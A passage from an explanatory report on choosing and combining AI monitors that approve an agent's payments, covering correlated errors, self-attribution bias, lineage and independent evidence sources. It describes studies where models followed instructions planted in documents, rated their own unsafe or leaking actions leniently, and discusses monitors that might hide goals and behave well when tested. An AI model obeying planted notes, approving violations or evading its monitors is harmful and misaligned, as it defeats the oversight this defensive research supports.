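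On ordinary tests, about 66% of program pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would explain. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, about 72% did, and the overlaps were stronger. So the programs' failures overlapped most on the inputs where a second check would be most useful.

The chance figure assumes that all tests are equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee found implausible. Some of the excess may therefore come from tests that are hard for any programmer, rather than from something language models have in common. Nogueira and colleagues separate ordinary tests from edge cases partly for this reason, but difficulty can still vary within each group. The cause doesn't affect how far to trust a pair of monitors, since a payment that both wrongly approve is lost either way, but it does affect how to improve the pair. Changing one of the models could help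 with mistakes particular to that kind of model, but it would do little for violations that are hard for anyone to detect.

The researchers measured how much more reliable a voting group was than its average member, and compared this with the gain that independent failures would have allowed. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of that possible gain, and groups of five achieved 44%. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, the figures were 27% for three and 24% for five. In the worked example, where two identical monitors cut the miss rate from 10% to 6.76% instead of 1%, the same calculation gives 36%. The two situations differ too much for a close comparison, but the example's invented numbers don't look too pessimistic.

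Voting raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 90% with three programs and 91% with five. No combination beat the best single model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Of its programs that passed an initial screening, 98% were fully correct, while the strongest pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 97%.

Nogueira and colleagues did not include the largest models of the time, and the stronger models in their sample failed in more distinctive ways than the weaker ones, so the failures of today's best models may overlap less than these figures suggest. But the researchers also read about 650 faulty programs and found that failures that looked different often had the same cause. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, most of which came from a single mistaken approach. Two monitors that disagree about individual invoices could likewise share a blind spot that a small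 test doesn't reveal.

### Why redundancy helps anyway

A second monitor can be useful even if its failures are not independent of the first's. Both experiments with coding models reject independence by a wide margin, yet they find that voting helps on average. A second monitor with the power to block a payment is useful if it catches even one violation that the first missed. However similar the two are, the share of violations that both miss can't exceed the share that the first misses alone. In the worked example with identical hard cases, the second monitor still stops about a third of the violations that the first misses.

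A company that relies on the naive sum may buy the wrong monitors. Knight and Leveson describe how some engineers had argued that each version of a program could be less reliable because voting among the versions would compensate. One suggestion was to order the programs by mail from hobbyists. The invoice company would make the same mistake if it replaced one good monitor with two cheap ones. By the naive sum, two monitors that each miss 10% would together miss only 1%, compared with 5% for the single monitor. If the two share their hard cases, they miss 6.76%, and the single monitor is better.

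### What changes with monitors

Some of these findings apply less directly to monitors, mainly because the system can combine their answers differently. A flight computer has to produce output constantly, so a vote makes sense, but a gateway can refuse an action when its monitors disagree. Swedish State Railways used a similar rule for trains around Gothenburg, where two programs controlled the signals and any disagreement turned the lights red.

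The rule for combining the monitors' verdicts matters a great deal when cases are hard. If the invoice company had three identical monitors and let the majority decide, they would miss 9.25% of violations, hardly better than the 10% that one monitor misses. Requiring all three to approve would reduce this to 5.5%. A majority of five would miss about 9.6%, more than a majority of three, because majority voting does worse on the hard violations. A single monitor misses 82% of them, but a majority of three misses 91%. Eckhardt and Lee proved in general that adding voters makes a wrong result more likely on any input that most of the population gets wrong. The modest gains from voting in the programming experiments may therefore understate what a second monitor with a veto can do, although with a veto, a false alarm from either monitor is enough to block a legitimate action.

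The experiments also used random inputs, not ones chosen to cause trouble. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that a reliability figure applies only to the mix of cases behind it. A fraudster whose forged invoice has gone through once will send more like it, which raises the share of hard violations. If half of the violations were hard instead of a tenth, the same two identical monitors would together miss 33.6% of them.

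A company can test whether its monitors fail independently. This isn't feasible for versions of critical software, which have to be so reliable that nobody can run enough tests, as Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. Monitors miss violations far more often, so an ordinary test can measure their joint miss rate. With 1,000 test violations, two independent monitors that each miss 10% would both miss about 10, while two with the same miss rate and the same hard cases would both miss about 68. The 52 violations behind Anthropic's 17% miss rate would be too few to distinguish these cases reliably, since the expected counts are 0.5 and 3.5.

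Finally, every program in these experiments received the same input, as N-version programming requires. Monitors can receive different inputs, and a forgery that is hard to detect from the invoice can be easy to detect from the order book. Such differences could make the covariance negative.

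## Choosing which models to use as monitors

The invoice company has four options for a monitor. It can ask the agent, in the same conversation, whether the payment it just prepared is right. It can put the question to the same model in a new conversation, to another model from the same developer, or to a rival developer's model. The later options generally demand more. For a new conversation, the company has to load the evidence again. It has to test another model separately, and using another developer means signing a second contract and letting a second company see the invoices. The company hopes the extra effort will give it a monitor that doesn't repeat the agent's mistakes.

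### The agent's own model

Asking in the same conversation is cheap because the server has already processed the text. But models tend to go easy on an action when the conversation presents it as their own. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, measured this by having ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate actions in three formats:

- **Same response:** the model writes a piece of code and rates it in one go.
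- **Next turn:** the code stands in the conversation as the model's previous message, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **New conversation:** the user pastes in the code and asks for a rating.

The four main datasets covered coding and computer use. In one, the models wrote patches for real software problems, and each project's own tests showed which patches worked. In another, the researchers planted code comments inviting unsafe changes and kept the cases where the model made those changes. A third had 200 prepared scenarios, half of them phishing or scam emails. In the fourth, an assistant that was about to be replaced could forward confidential documents to outsiders.

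The researchers knew which software patches worked, so they could check the ratings for accuracy. In a new conversation, the model rated a working patch above a faulty one in about 99% of random pairs. That fell to 92% in the next-turn format and 89% in the same-response format, mainly because the model gave its own faulty patches higher ratings. In one of the tests with planted comments, the bias made a monitor five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Letting a model reason at greater length made no consistent difference.

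Merely naming the model as the author does not cause the bias. When the researchers kept the new-conversation format and changed only the sentence about who wrote the patch, average ratings typically stayed within half a point on the ten-point scale. So the invoice company doesn't have to hide the agent's identity to avoid this bias, though hiding it might help against a monitor that is lenient on purpose.

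The bias is easy to miss in testing. When the patches came from a different model, the figure was also 99% in the other two formats. A company that tested a same-conversation monitor on a stock set of recorded actions would therefore measure 99%, but get about 90% once the monitor judged its own work.

Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, and only the software patches had a known right answer. The effect also varied by model. Seven of the ten models were harsher on essays they had not written when the conversation presented those essays as theirs. But the remedy, moving the action into a new conversation, is so easy that a company has little reason to wait for better evidence.

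A monitor that starts in a new conversation is not affected by anything that misled the agent earlier, but if it runs on the same model as the agent, it has the same blind spots. Avoiding them requires a different model.

### Other models, including rivals'

Using a different model from the same developer as the monitor largely avoids self-attribution bias, which Khullar and colleagues found mostly when a model rated its own output. But that model may still share the agent's training data and much of its training process. How much a company gains by using a rival developer's model instead depends on how much that model's mistakes differ from the agent's.

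*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, when both models in a pair got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. With three wrong options to choose from, random errors would have matched 33% of the time. On a second set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

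The researchers then estimated how much of this overlap was associated with a shared developer. On the first set, a shared developer added only about 2 percentage points, so two models of average accuracy from different companies still gave the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions both got wrong. Accuracy mattered more, with the rate about 13 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the second set, a shared developer added more, about 7 points, and a shared base architecture added another 8. Pairs with neither in common still matched on about 40% of joint errors, three times the chance rate.

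Models sold by different companies may also share a lineage. A Google model and one sold by the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

When both models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. A monitor that answers "approve" or "block" has only one way to be wrong about a violation, so two monitors that both miss it always agree. The company needs to know how often both monitors miss a violation, which the 60% doesn't measure.

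Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that comes closer. They call it CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For multiple-choice questions, observed agreement is the probability that two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options. Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their wrong answers evenly. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as unrelated ones would, 1 means they always agree, and a negative value means they agree less often than unrelated ones.

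The measure also works for yes-or-no verdicts. Two independent monitors that each miss 10% of violations would agree on 82% of violations, because both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. The two monitors from the earlier example that shared all their hard cases agree on 93.5%, which gives a CAPA of 0.64. If they shared only half of their hard cases, their CAPA would be 0.28.

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to check whether models are lenient towards models that resemble them. Nine judge models marked free-text answers from 39 other models as right or wrong, without an answer key. The more a model resembled the judge, the more of its answers the judge accepted, with an average correlation of 0.84. Good models resemble good judges, which could explain much of this correlation, so the researchers controlled for accuracy. The link remained statistically significant for all nine judges,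 with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge, a large Qwen model, accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model but 67% of those from a more accurate Llama model.

Kim and colleagues, who found a similar pattern in their own data, explain that a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same one. If the invoice agent matches "additional services, June" to an order for office cleaning, a monitor that interprets orders the same way will let the payment through. A monitor's resemblance to the main agent therefore matters as much as its resemblance to the other monitors.

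The overlap also seems to grow as models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same band. Mistakes were more alike in the more accurate bands, and differences in question difficulty explained little of the trend. Errors in the answer keys could explain some of it, because two good models that both answer a mislabelled question correctly would count as making the same mistake. Both studies also used exam-style questions and models that are now old.

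Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. For 5.2% of the questions, all 67 models, from 21 providers, gave wrong answers. A statistical model that allowed for the correlations between the language models predicted 2.3%. So a company with three or more monitors can't work out how often all of them will fail by comparing them in pairs. It has to count the cases that every monitor misses.

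### A different kind of judge

If rival language models make similar mistakes, a judge that works differently might do better. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. All the models answered the same 5,003 questions that people had already answered, such as whether an essay or a chatbot's reply met a given criterion.

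The decision models were far cheaper than the language models and often about as accurate, but both tended to be wrong on the same cases. On 84 of Jev's most confident mistakes, the three language models gave the same wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. For the Decider's mistakes, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated most of the mistakes.

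Some of these mistakes are debatable. On the sets where several people judged each item, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items where those people disagreed. Rubrics also omit conventions that human raters may know, and every model is given the same incomplete text. Ambiguous directives cause a similar problem, and using a differently built monitor doesn't solve it.

The researchers also replayed an arrangement in which a decision model answers when its confidence is high and passes other items to a language model. This saved money, but with the cheaper language models as the fallback, it improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that judges that work in different ways may still make the same mistakes.

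### When disagreement is only noise

These studies suggest that a company should look hard for monitors that disagree, but monitors can disagree because one of them is bad. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) examined 31,900 ensembles (groups of models whose answers a system combines) built from 30 models. One common measure of diversity was almost equivalent to low average accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.99 in groups of three, so a builder who maximised it would mostly be selecting bad models.

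Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, studied the same problem in monitors. Jha tested 24 open models from nine lineages on spotting hidden backdoors in short programs. Each backdoored program passed the visible tests but failed on a secret input. The main test mixed 172 backdoored programs, written by a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 1,203 honest ones. Jha scored each monitor by how well it ranked backdoored programs above honest ones while flagging at most 10% of the honest ones. Random guessing would score 0.05 and a perfect monitor would score 1. The 24 monitors scored between 0.03 and 0.80.

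Jha credits Koran and colleagues (2026) with showing that 94.6% of diverse five-monitor groups built entirely from GPT-4.1-mini beat a single call to the larger GPT-4.1 at about the same cost. Those monitors differed only in their prompts and fine-tuning, which left open whether using models from different lineages would improve monitoring further.

The better a monitor was, the more it agreed with the others, with a rank correlation of 0.84. To see why, Jha split monitor m's score on a backdoored program i into two parts:

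score = λₘ × d(i) + eₘ(i)

Here d(i) is how easy the backdoor is to detect, λₘ is how closely the monitor's scores follow d(i), and eₘ(i) is the monitor's own error. Two good monitors agree because the scores of both follow d(i), meaning that both find the detectable backdoors, while two weak monitors disagree because their scores mostly reflect their own errors. The shared dependence on d(i) contributed 0.008 to agreement in the weakest quarter of pairs and 0.219 in the strongest quarter, while the agreement between errors hardly changed.

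Low agreement between monitors is therefore a poor reason to choose them. Among Jha's 276 pairs, the correlation between two monitors barely predicted how much the pair improved on its better member. Builders still often pick the groups with the lowest average correlation.

Pairing monitors from different lineages did not help either. Jha kept one monitor fixed and compared partners of similar skill from its own lineage and from others. Pairs with a partner from another lineage scored 0.008 lower, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Jha then chose groups using one attacker's programs and tested them on programs by six other attackers. The best single monitor scored 0.733. The best group of three scored 0.723, whether Jha chose it for skill alone or also gave moderate weight to low agreement among its members. A group chosen only for low agreement scored 0.068, barely better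 than guessing.

Better instructions made a bigger difference. One small model's score rose from 0.07 to 0.23 over six versions of the prompt. The largest model in the pool, with 32 billion parameters, scored only 0.17, so candidate monitors need testing whatever their size.

### How far the result carries

Jha's preprint has a single author and covers only single-step code, with open models of at most 32 billion parameters. Agents that act over many steps might show a different pattern, and so might the larger models that companies would use as monitors. The lineage result was also unstable. With 22 monitors, those of the same lineage agreed significantly more than those of different lineages, but the difference was no longer significant when Jha added two more monitors.

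The preprint is also less useful to a company that only wants to buy good monitors, because most of the monitors in the pool were weak. The comparison of lineages among the strongest ones had only three data points, and Jha acknowledges that it settles nothing. So the preprint gives good evidence against adding a weak monitor just because it comes from a different lineage, but hardly any on whether to pair two strong monitors from different lineages.

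How Jha combined the monitors also matters, because averaging their scores could let a confident "harmless" from one monitor cancel an alarm from another. A gateway that requires every monitor's approval keeps the alarm. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* suggests how often averaging and voting can lose correct answers. In all 31,900 of its groups, some member was right on questions that the best member got wrong, yet a majority vote beat the best member in only about 10% of groups of three. Requiring every monitor's approval would preserve those correct answers when they are alarms, but also preserve false alarms.

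On balance, when monitors' mistakes are honest, the evidence for choosing them by skill is much stronger than the evidence for choosing them by lineage. On exam questions, models with different developers or architectures make somewhat different errors, and in the programming experiments, mixed groups produced larger gains than repeats of one model. But nobody has shown that these differences help a strong pair of monitors catch noticeably more violations.

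### Why rivals share flaws

Competing developers train their models on much of the same public text, using similar architectures and methods. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that models from different companies can therefore form a monoculture, in which a flaw common to all of them looks like agreement. Developers can also train one model on another's output. According to Rao and Callison-Burch, the code that Perplexity released with the Decider uses an OpenAI model to label some of the training examples. That model is from the same family as one of the judges in their comparison, and they can't tell how much this contributed to the shared errors.

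The later stages of training may matter as much as the data. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards similar mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) took seven methods that developers use to make models behave well, and judged which of seven conditions might cause each method to fail.

Three of the methods fit easily into current training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs and training favours what they prefer. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback has another model do the rating, guided by written principles. In weak-to-strong training, a stronger model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels. Dung and Mai judged all three vulnerable to the same five conditions:

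- capabilities grow very large or jump suddenly
- a model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' aims
- narrow training on something harmful, such as insecure code, makes the model misbehave more widely
- judging an answer is not much easier than producing one
- good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations

The two methods in which one AI teaches another are also vulnerable to collusion between the AIs. The methods with the fewest weak points in the analysis need a very different kind of training. One of them is iterated amplification, and according to the paper, no leading model is known to have been trained with it. Another, Scientist AI, would probably produce much less capable systems for the foreseeable future.

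Dung and Mai reason about how methods could fail but don't measure how often this happens, and they call their analysis highly exploratory. It also doesn't cover monitoring. It is still relevant to buying a monitor, because two companies that share no code can give their models the same weakness by training them the same way. If the manager at the invoice company buys from a rival AI company, the monitor will be a separately trained model, but probably not a fundamentally different kind.

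### When the monitor itself may be untrustworthy

Besides making honest mistakes, a capable monitor might pursue a goal of its own. Its skill would then be no reassurance, because it could recognise a violation and approve it anyway. Copies of one model have the same weights, so if one copy has such a goal, the others very likely do too. A model that another developer trained separately would have to acquire a compatible goal independently.

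Suppose for illustration that each lineage has a 5% chance of being untrustworthy in this way. With two monitors from the same lineage, the chance that both are untrustworthy is also 5%. With monitors from two lineages, it would be 0.25% if the causes were independent. Similar training makes independence unlikely, so the true figure lies at an unknown point between these two. Even 2% would be a larger improvement than would be expected from a second lineage based on Jha's experiment.

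*The Case for Mixed Deployment* argues that failures are probably less correlated among models from different developers than among models from the same one. It also argues that researchers should keep working on a second-best training method if it would succeed in different cases from the best one. On that view, a somewhat less skilled monitor can be worth having because it is unlikely to be corrupt for the same reason as the others.

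Jha's results neither support nor undermine this, because nothing in the experiment gave a monitor a reason to hide what it had found. Ordinary tests can't settle it either, since a monitor with a hidden goal might behave well whenever it suspects a test. Khullar and colleagues point out that poor results don't prove bad intent, because self-attribution bias makes honest models judge themselves leniently in much the same way. The case for diversity here rests on reasoning about how models come to have goals. It is more persuasive for companies whose agents could do serious harm than for those mainly worried about forged invoices.

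### What another provider gets to see

Using a monitor on a rival provider's servers means sending that provider the evidence the monitor needs. The invoice company would give a second provider its suppliers' names, prices, bank details and emails. That creates another place where data can leak and another set of passwords to protect. The risk is greater for an AI developer that wants a competitor's model to watch its coding agents, because the competitor would see the code. The competitor would also need some assurance that its model was only monitoring the agents and not helping to build a rival product.

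A company can avoid most of this by running an open model from another lineage on its own machines. Such a model need not be much worse at monitoring. Jha's two best monitors, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-26B, scored 0.80 and 0.78, and Jha cites 0.78 for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.1 on the same kind of test. The scores come from separate studies of one task, so they show only that a small open monitor is worth testing. The company would have to buy or rent suitable hardware and install updates itself.

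### A procedure for choosing

The company can now choose in an order that puts the best-supported criteria first.

1. **Rule out what it can't use.** Strike off any provider that may not see the data, and any arrangement in which the agent rates its own action in the same conversation.
2. **Test each candidate alone.** Use the company's own violations and legitimate payments, try several prompts for each model, and set every candidate to the same rate of false alarms. Include a fresh copy of the main agent's model, since it may turn out to be the best.
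3. **Keep the strongest as the first monitor.** If it shares the agent's lineage and another candidate does nearly as well, prefer the other.
4. **Choose the second by what it adds.** Count how many of the first monitor's misses each candidate catches.
5. **Use lineage to break near-ties.** Check which pretrained model each candidate descends from, as far as the developer discloses it, and whether its developer trained it on another model's outputs. Give this more weight if the agent could do serious damage or if nobody can vouch for the monitors.
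6. **Repeat the comparison on new cases.** The winner of a contest between several candidates usually owes part of its lead to luck.

An invented example shows why the fourth step doesn't simply look for disagreement. Monitor A is the strongest and misses 100 of 1,000 test violations. The company is considering three partners, each with the same rate of false alarms:

| Candidate | Misses alone | Disagrees with A | CAPA with A | Missed by both |
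| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | 110 | 8% | 0.57 | 65 |
| C | 150 | 14% | 0.36 | 55 |
| D | 600 | 54% | 0.07 | 80 |

C is the best partner for A because it catches 45 of the violations that A misses. B has the best individual score. D disagrees with A most often and has the lowest CAPA, so either measure of diversity would select it, but it misses most violations and adds the least to A. This comparison doesn't include who developed each model, but if B and C had added nearly the same amount, a separate lineage would have been a fair reason to prefer one of them.

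Before it signs a contract for C, the company should compare adding C with making A more sensitive. Two monitors that can each veto a payment raise more false alarms than one, up to twice as many. If the company lowered A's threshold for flagging payments until A alone raised that many false alarms, A would also catch some of the 100 violations it now misses. If A caught 45 of them, the company could keep the lower threshold and save the cost of a second monitor.

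## Giving monitors different evidence and combining their verdicts

Three monitors from rival developers can all approve a payment to a fraudster's bank account if each reads only the same forged invoice. If one read the invoice, another the company's own record of the supplier, and the third the supplier's web portal, the last two would catch the fraud, even with cheaper models. Zanolini (2026) uses this example in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* to argue that three monitors reading the same document are equivalent to one.

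Accountants have long used this principle. Under segregation of duties, the person who requests a payment does not control the records that others check it against. In a three-way match, a clerk compares the purchase order, the record of goods received and the invoice before paying. As Zanolini notes, published designs for AI monitors rarely do anything similar. Usually every monitor reads the agent's whole history, and the system averages their scores or counts their votes.

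### Different evidence or a different model

*Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) compares the two kinds of diversity directly. An unsafe proposal went through only if two calls to a language model both approved it. The second call used either the same model or another one, and read either the same source or an independent one. The table gives the share of unsafe proposals that both calls approved:

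| | Same source | Independent source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different model | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing only the source cut the rate by 41 points, while changing only the model cut it by 11. The benchmark focuses on faults in data, which favours new sources, and a test of difficult judgements might rank the two differently. An independent source also helps only if it is still sound when the first one fails. When two different models shared an out-of-date source, giving one of them another source lowered the rate from 81.7% to 7.3%. When every source was degraded, 41.4% of unsafe proposals still got through, even with both a different model and a different source.

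Separating the evidence can help even when one model does all the reading. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, had each of five models prepare 80 payments from five documents. In 54 of the payments, one document contained a planted instruction. Claude Opus 4.8 ignored these instructions, but the other four models followed them and produced a wrong payment in 72% to 100% of the attacked cases when they read all the documents together.

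The researchers then had the same models read each document in a separate call, so that an instruction in one document could not affect how the model read the others. A program accepted a value only if at least four of the five documents supported it. No wrong payment went through, and the program withheld payment in at most 6% of cases. With only 54 attacked payments per model, the true failure rate could still be about 5%.

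### What counts as one source

Two documents count as one source if whoever falsifies the first can also falsify the second. Pandey and colleagues turn this into a number. For each record i that supports a fact, let D(i) be the set of parties that could each falsify the record on their own. The number of independent sources is then

m = the size of the smallest set of parties that includes at least one member of every D(i)

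So m is the smallest number of parties an attacker would have to corrupt to falsify every record. Suppose the order book, the invoice and the supplier's portal all give the same price. The purchasing department could falsify the order book, and the supplier could falsify the invoice and the portal. An attacker would have to corrupt both parties to falsify all three records, so m is 2.

Independent sources may be scarcer than they look. Pandey and colleagues examined 450 packages from npm, a public library of JavaScript code, for evidence of where each came from. About 16% seemed to have three separate confirmations of their origin, but two of the three kinds came from GitHub, the site that hosts the code, so no package had more than two independent sources. Of 70,966 people and organisations on sanctions lists, about three-quarters were listed by only one authority.

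Adding monitors does not make up for a shared source. In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) show that if three approvals out of five are enough, one out-of-date data feed that reaches three reviewers can get an action approved. Adding a sixth or seventh reviewer does not help, because the same three approvals are still enough. In their simulation, where two of three reviewers had to approve, different models sharing a faulty source approved 96.8% of unsafe actions, compared with 97.3% for copies of one model. Separate sources reduced the rate to 6.7%. But He and Yu programmed how faults spread, so these figures illustrate the theory and are weak evidence about real models. They designed a test for real models but did not run it.

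Some facts have only one source. Pandey and colleagues prove that if an attacker might control that source, no rule can safely act on the fact without a record that the attacker can't alter. They therefore check the supplier's bank account against a list of accounts verified when the supplier signed up, and against the account holder's name at the bank. The amount on an invoice also has only one source, because only the supplier decides what to bill. Other records can't confirm the figure, but a program can check that it is within what the company authorised.

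The invoice company therefore has to count sources separately for each fact. An order book without bank details can support the amount but not the account number.

### Safe rules and live rules

An approval rule is safe if it never lets a bad action through, and live if it never blocks a good one. A gateway can easily achieve either one alone, by refusing everything or approving everything. To achieve both, the company needs some idea of which monitors may be wrong at the same time.

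Under a one-flag-stops rule, the gateway refuses a payment if any monitor objects, while under an all-must-approve rule it pays only if every monitor approves. The two rules give the same result when all the monitors answer. But if one monitor crashes and the others approve, only the all-must-approve rule blocks the payment. Under both rules, adding monitors produces more false alarms, so the gateway refuses more legitimate payments.

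A majority vote tolerates a lone false alarm, but it is less safe because if three of five monitors read the same forged invoice, they outvote the two that read other records. Majorities can also do badly when nobody is attacking, because language models acting as judges tend to approve too much. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) had 14 models judge whether other models' outputs were valid. Under a majority vote, the largest error across six sets of human-labelled outputs was 14.8%. The largest error was 2.8% when any four models could reject an output and the researchers had repaired the data.

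A rule that counts sources rather than approvals allows payment only if the monitors that approve have read at least two independent sources between them. The three monitors that read the forged invoice then count as one source.

### Nine monitors on a grid

Monitors can share a model as well as a source. Suppose the company runs three models on each of three sources, which makes nine monitors. One source contains a forgery, and something else, such as a planted note, deceives every monitor that runs on model B:

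| | Invoice (forged) | Supplier record | Supplier's portal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | wrong | right | right |
| Model B (deceived) | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Model C | wrong | right | right |

If the payment is a fraud, the five wrong monitors approve it, so under a majority vote the payment goes through. If the same faults affect the check of a correct payment, the five wrong monitors refuse it and only four approve. To get both cases right, a rule that counts votes would have to refuse a payment with five approvals but allow one with four, which is impossible.

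Weighting the votes doesn't help either. A weighted vote would work only if the five wrong monitors had less than half of the total weight whichever source and model failed. Each monitor is wrong in five of the nine combinations of one source and one model, so the wrong monitors have five-ninths of the weight on average and more than half in at least one combination.

The pattern of approvals does distinguish the two cases. The five monitors that approve the fraud all fit within one row and one column. The four that approve the correct payment form the corners of a square, and one row and one column can cover at most three corners. So the gateway should refuse any payment whose approvers all fit within one row and one column, and make all other payments. This rule comes from distributed computing, where engineers list which machines may fail together instead of assuming a maximum number of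 failures.

Larger grids need it less. With four models and four sources, the same kind of attack deceives seven of the sixteen monitors, so requiring eight approvals is both safe and live.

### Zanolini's twelve monitors

Zanolini tested whether real monitors fail in this pattern. The test paired each of four small open models (Llama, Ministral, Qwen and Gemma) with each of three sources, making twelve monitors. The sources were the invoice email, the supplier's record in the accounting system and the supplier's portal, and any one of them was enough to check the whole payment. All twelve also read the agent's "justification", a free-text note attached to the payment. The attacks used forged records and notes planted in a source or in the justification. Some were meant to get a fraudulent payment approved, others to get a correct payment blocked.

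Zanolini pre-registered a pilot, fixing the predictions and pass marks before querying any model. The main prediction, that failures would follow the grid, was wrong. Two attacks between them deceived all twelve monitors, which in the classical theory means that no rule can be both safe and live. Because of that result, Zanolini cancelled the planned larger study, following a criterion set in advance.

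The pilot's data suggested a different pattern. Every attack that reliably got frauds approved had entered through one source and deceived only the monitors that read it. The attacks that blocked correct payments deceived many more, because all the monitors read the justification, and one note there could deceive eight to ten of them across several models and all three sources. The two attacks that between them deceived all twelve monitors only blocked correct payments. Neither could get a fraud paid, so it was misleading to list them with the forgeries.

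This explanation came after the data, so Zanolini fixed a new set of predictions before running a second study with new payments and new attacks. Three of the four main predictions held. As expected, each set of monitors deceived into approving a fraud consisted of exactly the monitors that read a particular source. Shared models and sources together predicted joint failures better than shared models alone. A shared source was a good predictor by itself (rank correlation 0.698), while a shared model was almost no help (0.010). This agrees with Jha's finding that lineage added little when monitors were looking for backdoors.

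The third successful prediction was that a rule requiring two sources would block fewer correct payments than the best vote count that was equally safe. On attacks not used to tune the rules, the results were:

| Approval rule | Frauds approved | Correct payments blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All twelve must approve | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Majority (seven of twelve) | 0.0% | 57.1% |
| Best fixed number of votes (five of twelve) | 0.1% | 33.2% |
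| Row-and-column rule | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Votes weighted by past accuracy | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| At least two sources | 0.1% | 0.9% |

The row-and-column rule does worse than the two-source rule because it guards against one model approving a fraud no matter which source it reads, and that did not happen in this test. Nearly all the correct payments in the test came with an attack, so the right-hand column overstates how many payments the company would lose in an ordinary month.

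The two-source rule beat the weighted vote by 6.5 points (95% interval 3.3 to 9.8), but the interval extends below the 5-point advantage Zanolini had required. When the tuning left out all the attacks aimed at one of the four models, the advantage fell to between 3.6 and 5.3 points, depending on the model, and reached 5 for only one of them. The advantage is probably real, but its size depends on the attacks.

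The 0.1% of frauds that got through involved a forged record and an unrelated mistake by a monitor on another source. Requiring at least two approvals to remain after ignoring any one source stopped these frauds too, but it blocked 13.2% of correct payments, far more than predicted.

### The failed test and the rule engine

Only the most ambitious prediction failed, which was that some rule would be both safe and live against every attack in the study. One planted note led ten of the twelve monitors to refuse correct payments. The two that still approved them ran on different models, but both read the invoice.

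No approval rule can deal with this, because a forged invoice could produce the same verdicts as the planted note. If the gateway pays when those two monitors approve, a forged invoice could get a fraud through. If it refuses, the planted note blocks a correct payment. Zanolini committed in advance to treating this outcome as a negative result and reports it as one.

The plan for the second study also included a version with a thirteenth monitor, a rule engine, which is an ordinary program that compares the payment with the supplier's record field by field. It reads no prose, so a note can't influence it. The rule engine still approved the correct payment in the attack whose note had defeated the other twelve monitors. Its approval and those of the two invoice readers came from two sources, so the payment went through. With the engine added, the two-source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments,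 compared with 5.8% for the best vote count. The condition for a safe and live rule now held for all the measured attacks.

A single rule engine does not guarantee this, though. Suppose the company has two language models reading the invoice and the portal, and a rule engine checking the supplier's record. If a note causes both models to refuse a correct payment, only the engine approves it. The company can't pay on that approval alone, because a fraudster could also obtain it by altering the supplier's record. If the company replaces one of the models with a second engine that checks the portal, at least two monitors will still be right after any single misleading note or forged record. If an attacker forges one record and misleads every model at the same time, the company needs three engines checking three independent records.

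The language models handle tasks that a rule engine can't, such as reading an invoice email so that its amount can be compared, or judging whether a payment that matches every record is nevertheless a duplicate. Zanolini concedes that the three engines would be enough if every source were a structured record with the same fields.

The company can also withhold the agent's justification, which is the main route by which planted notes reach the monitors. When Zanolini did this, every note that had worked through the justification lost nearly all its effect, and blocking rates were within 5 points of the monitors' ordinary error rate. This did not make the models themselves harder to persuade, and notes planted in a source could still reach the monitors that read that source.

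### Larger models

Zanolini also tried four larger models on a sample of the pilot's payments: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and the open model DeepSeek-V3.2. These tests were not pre-registered. Each model read the three sources separately.

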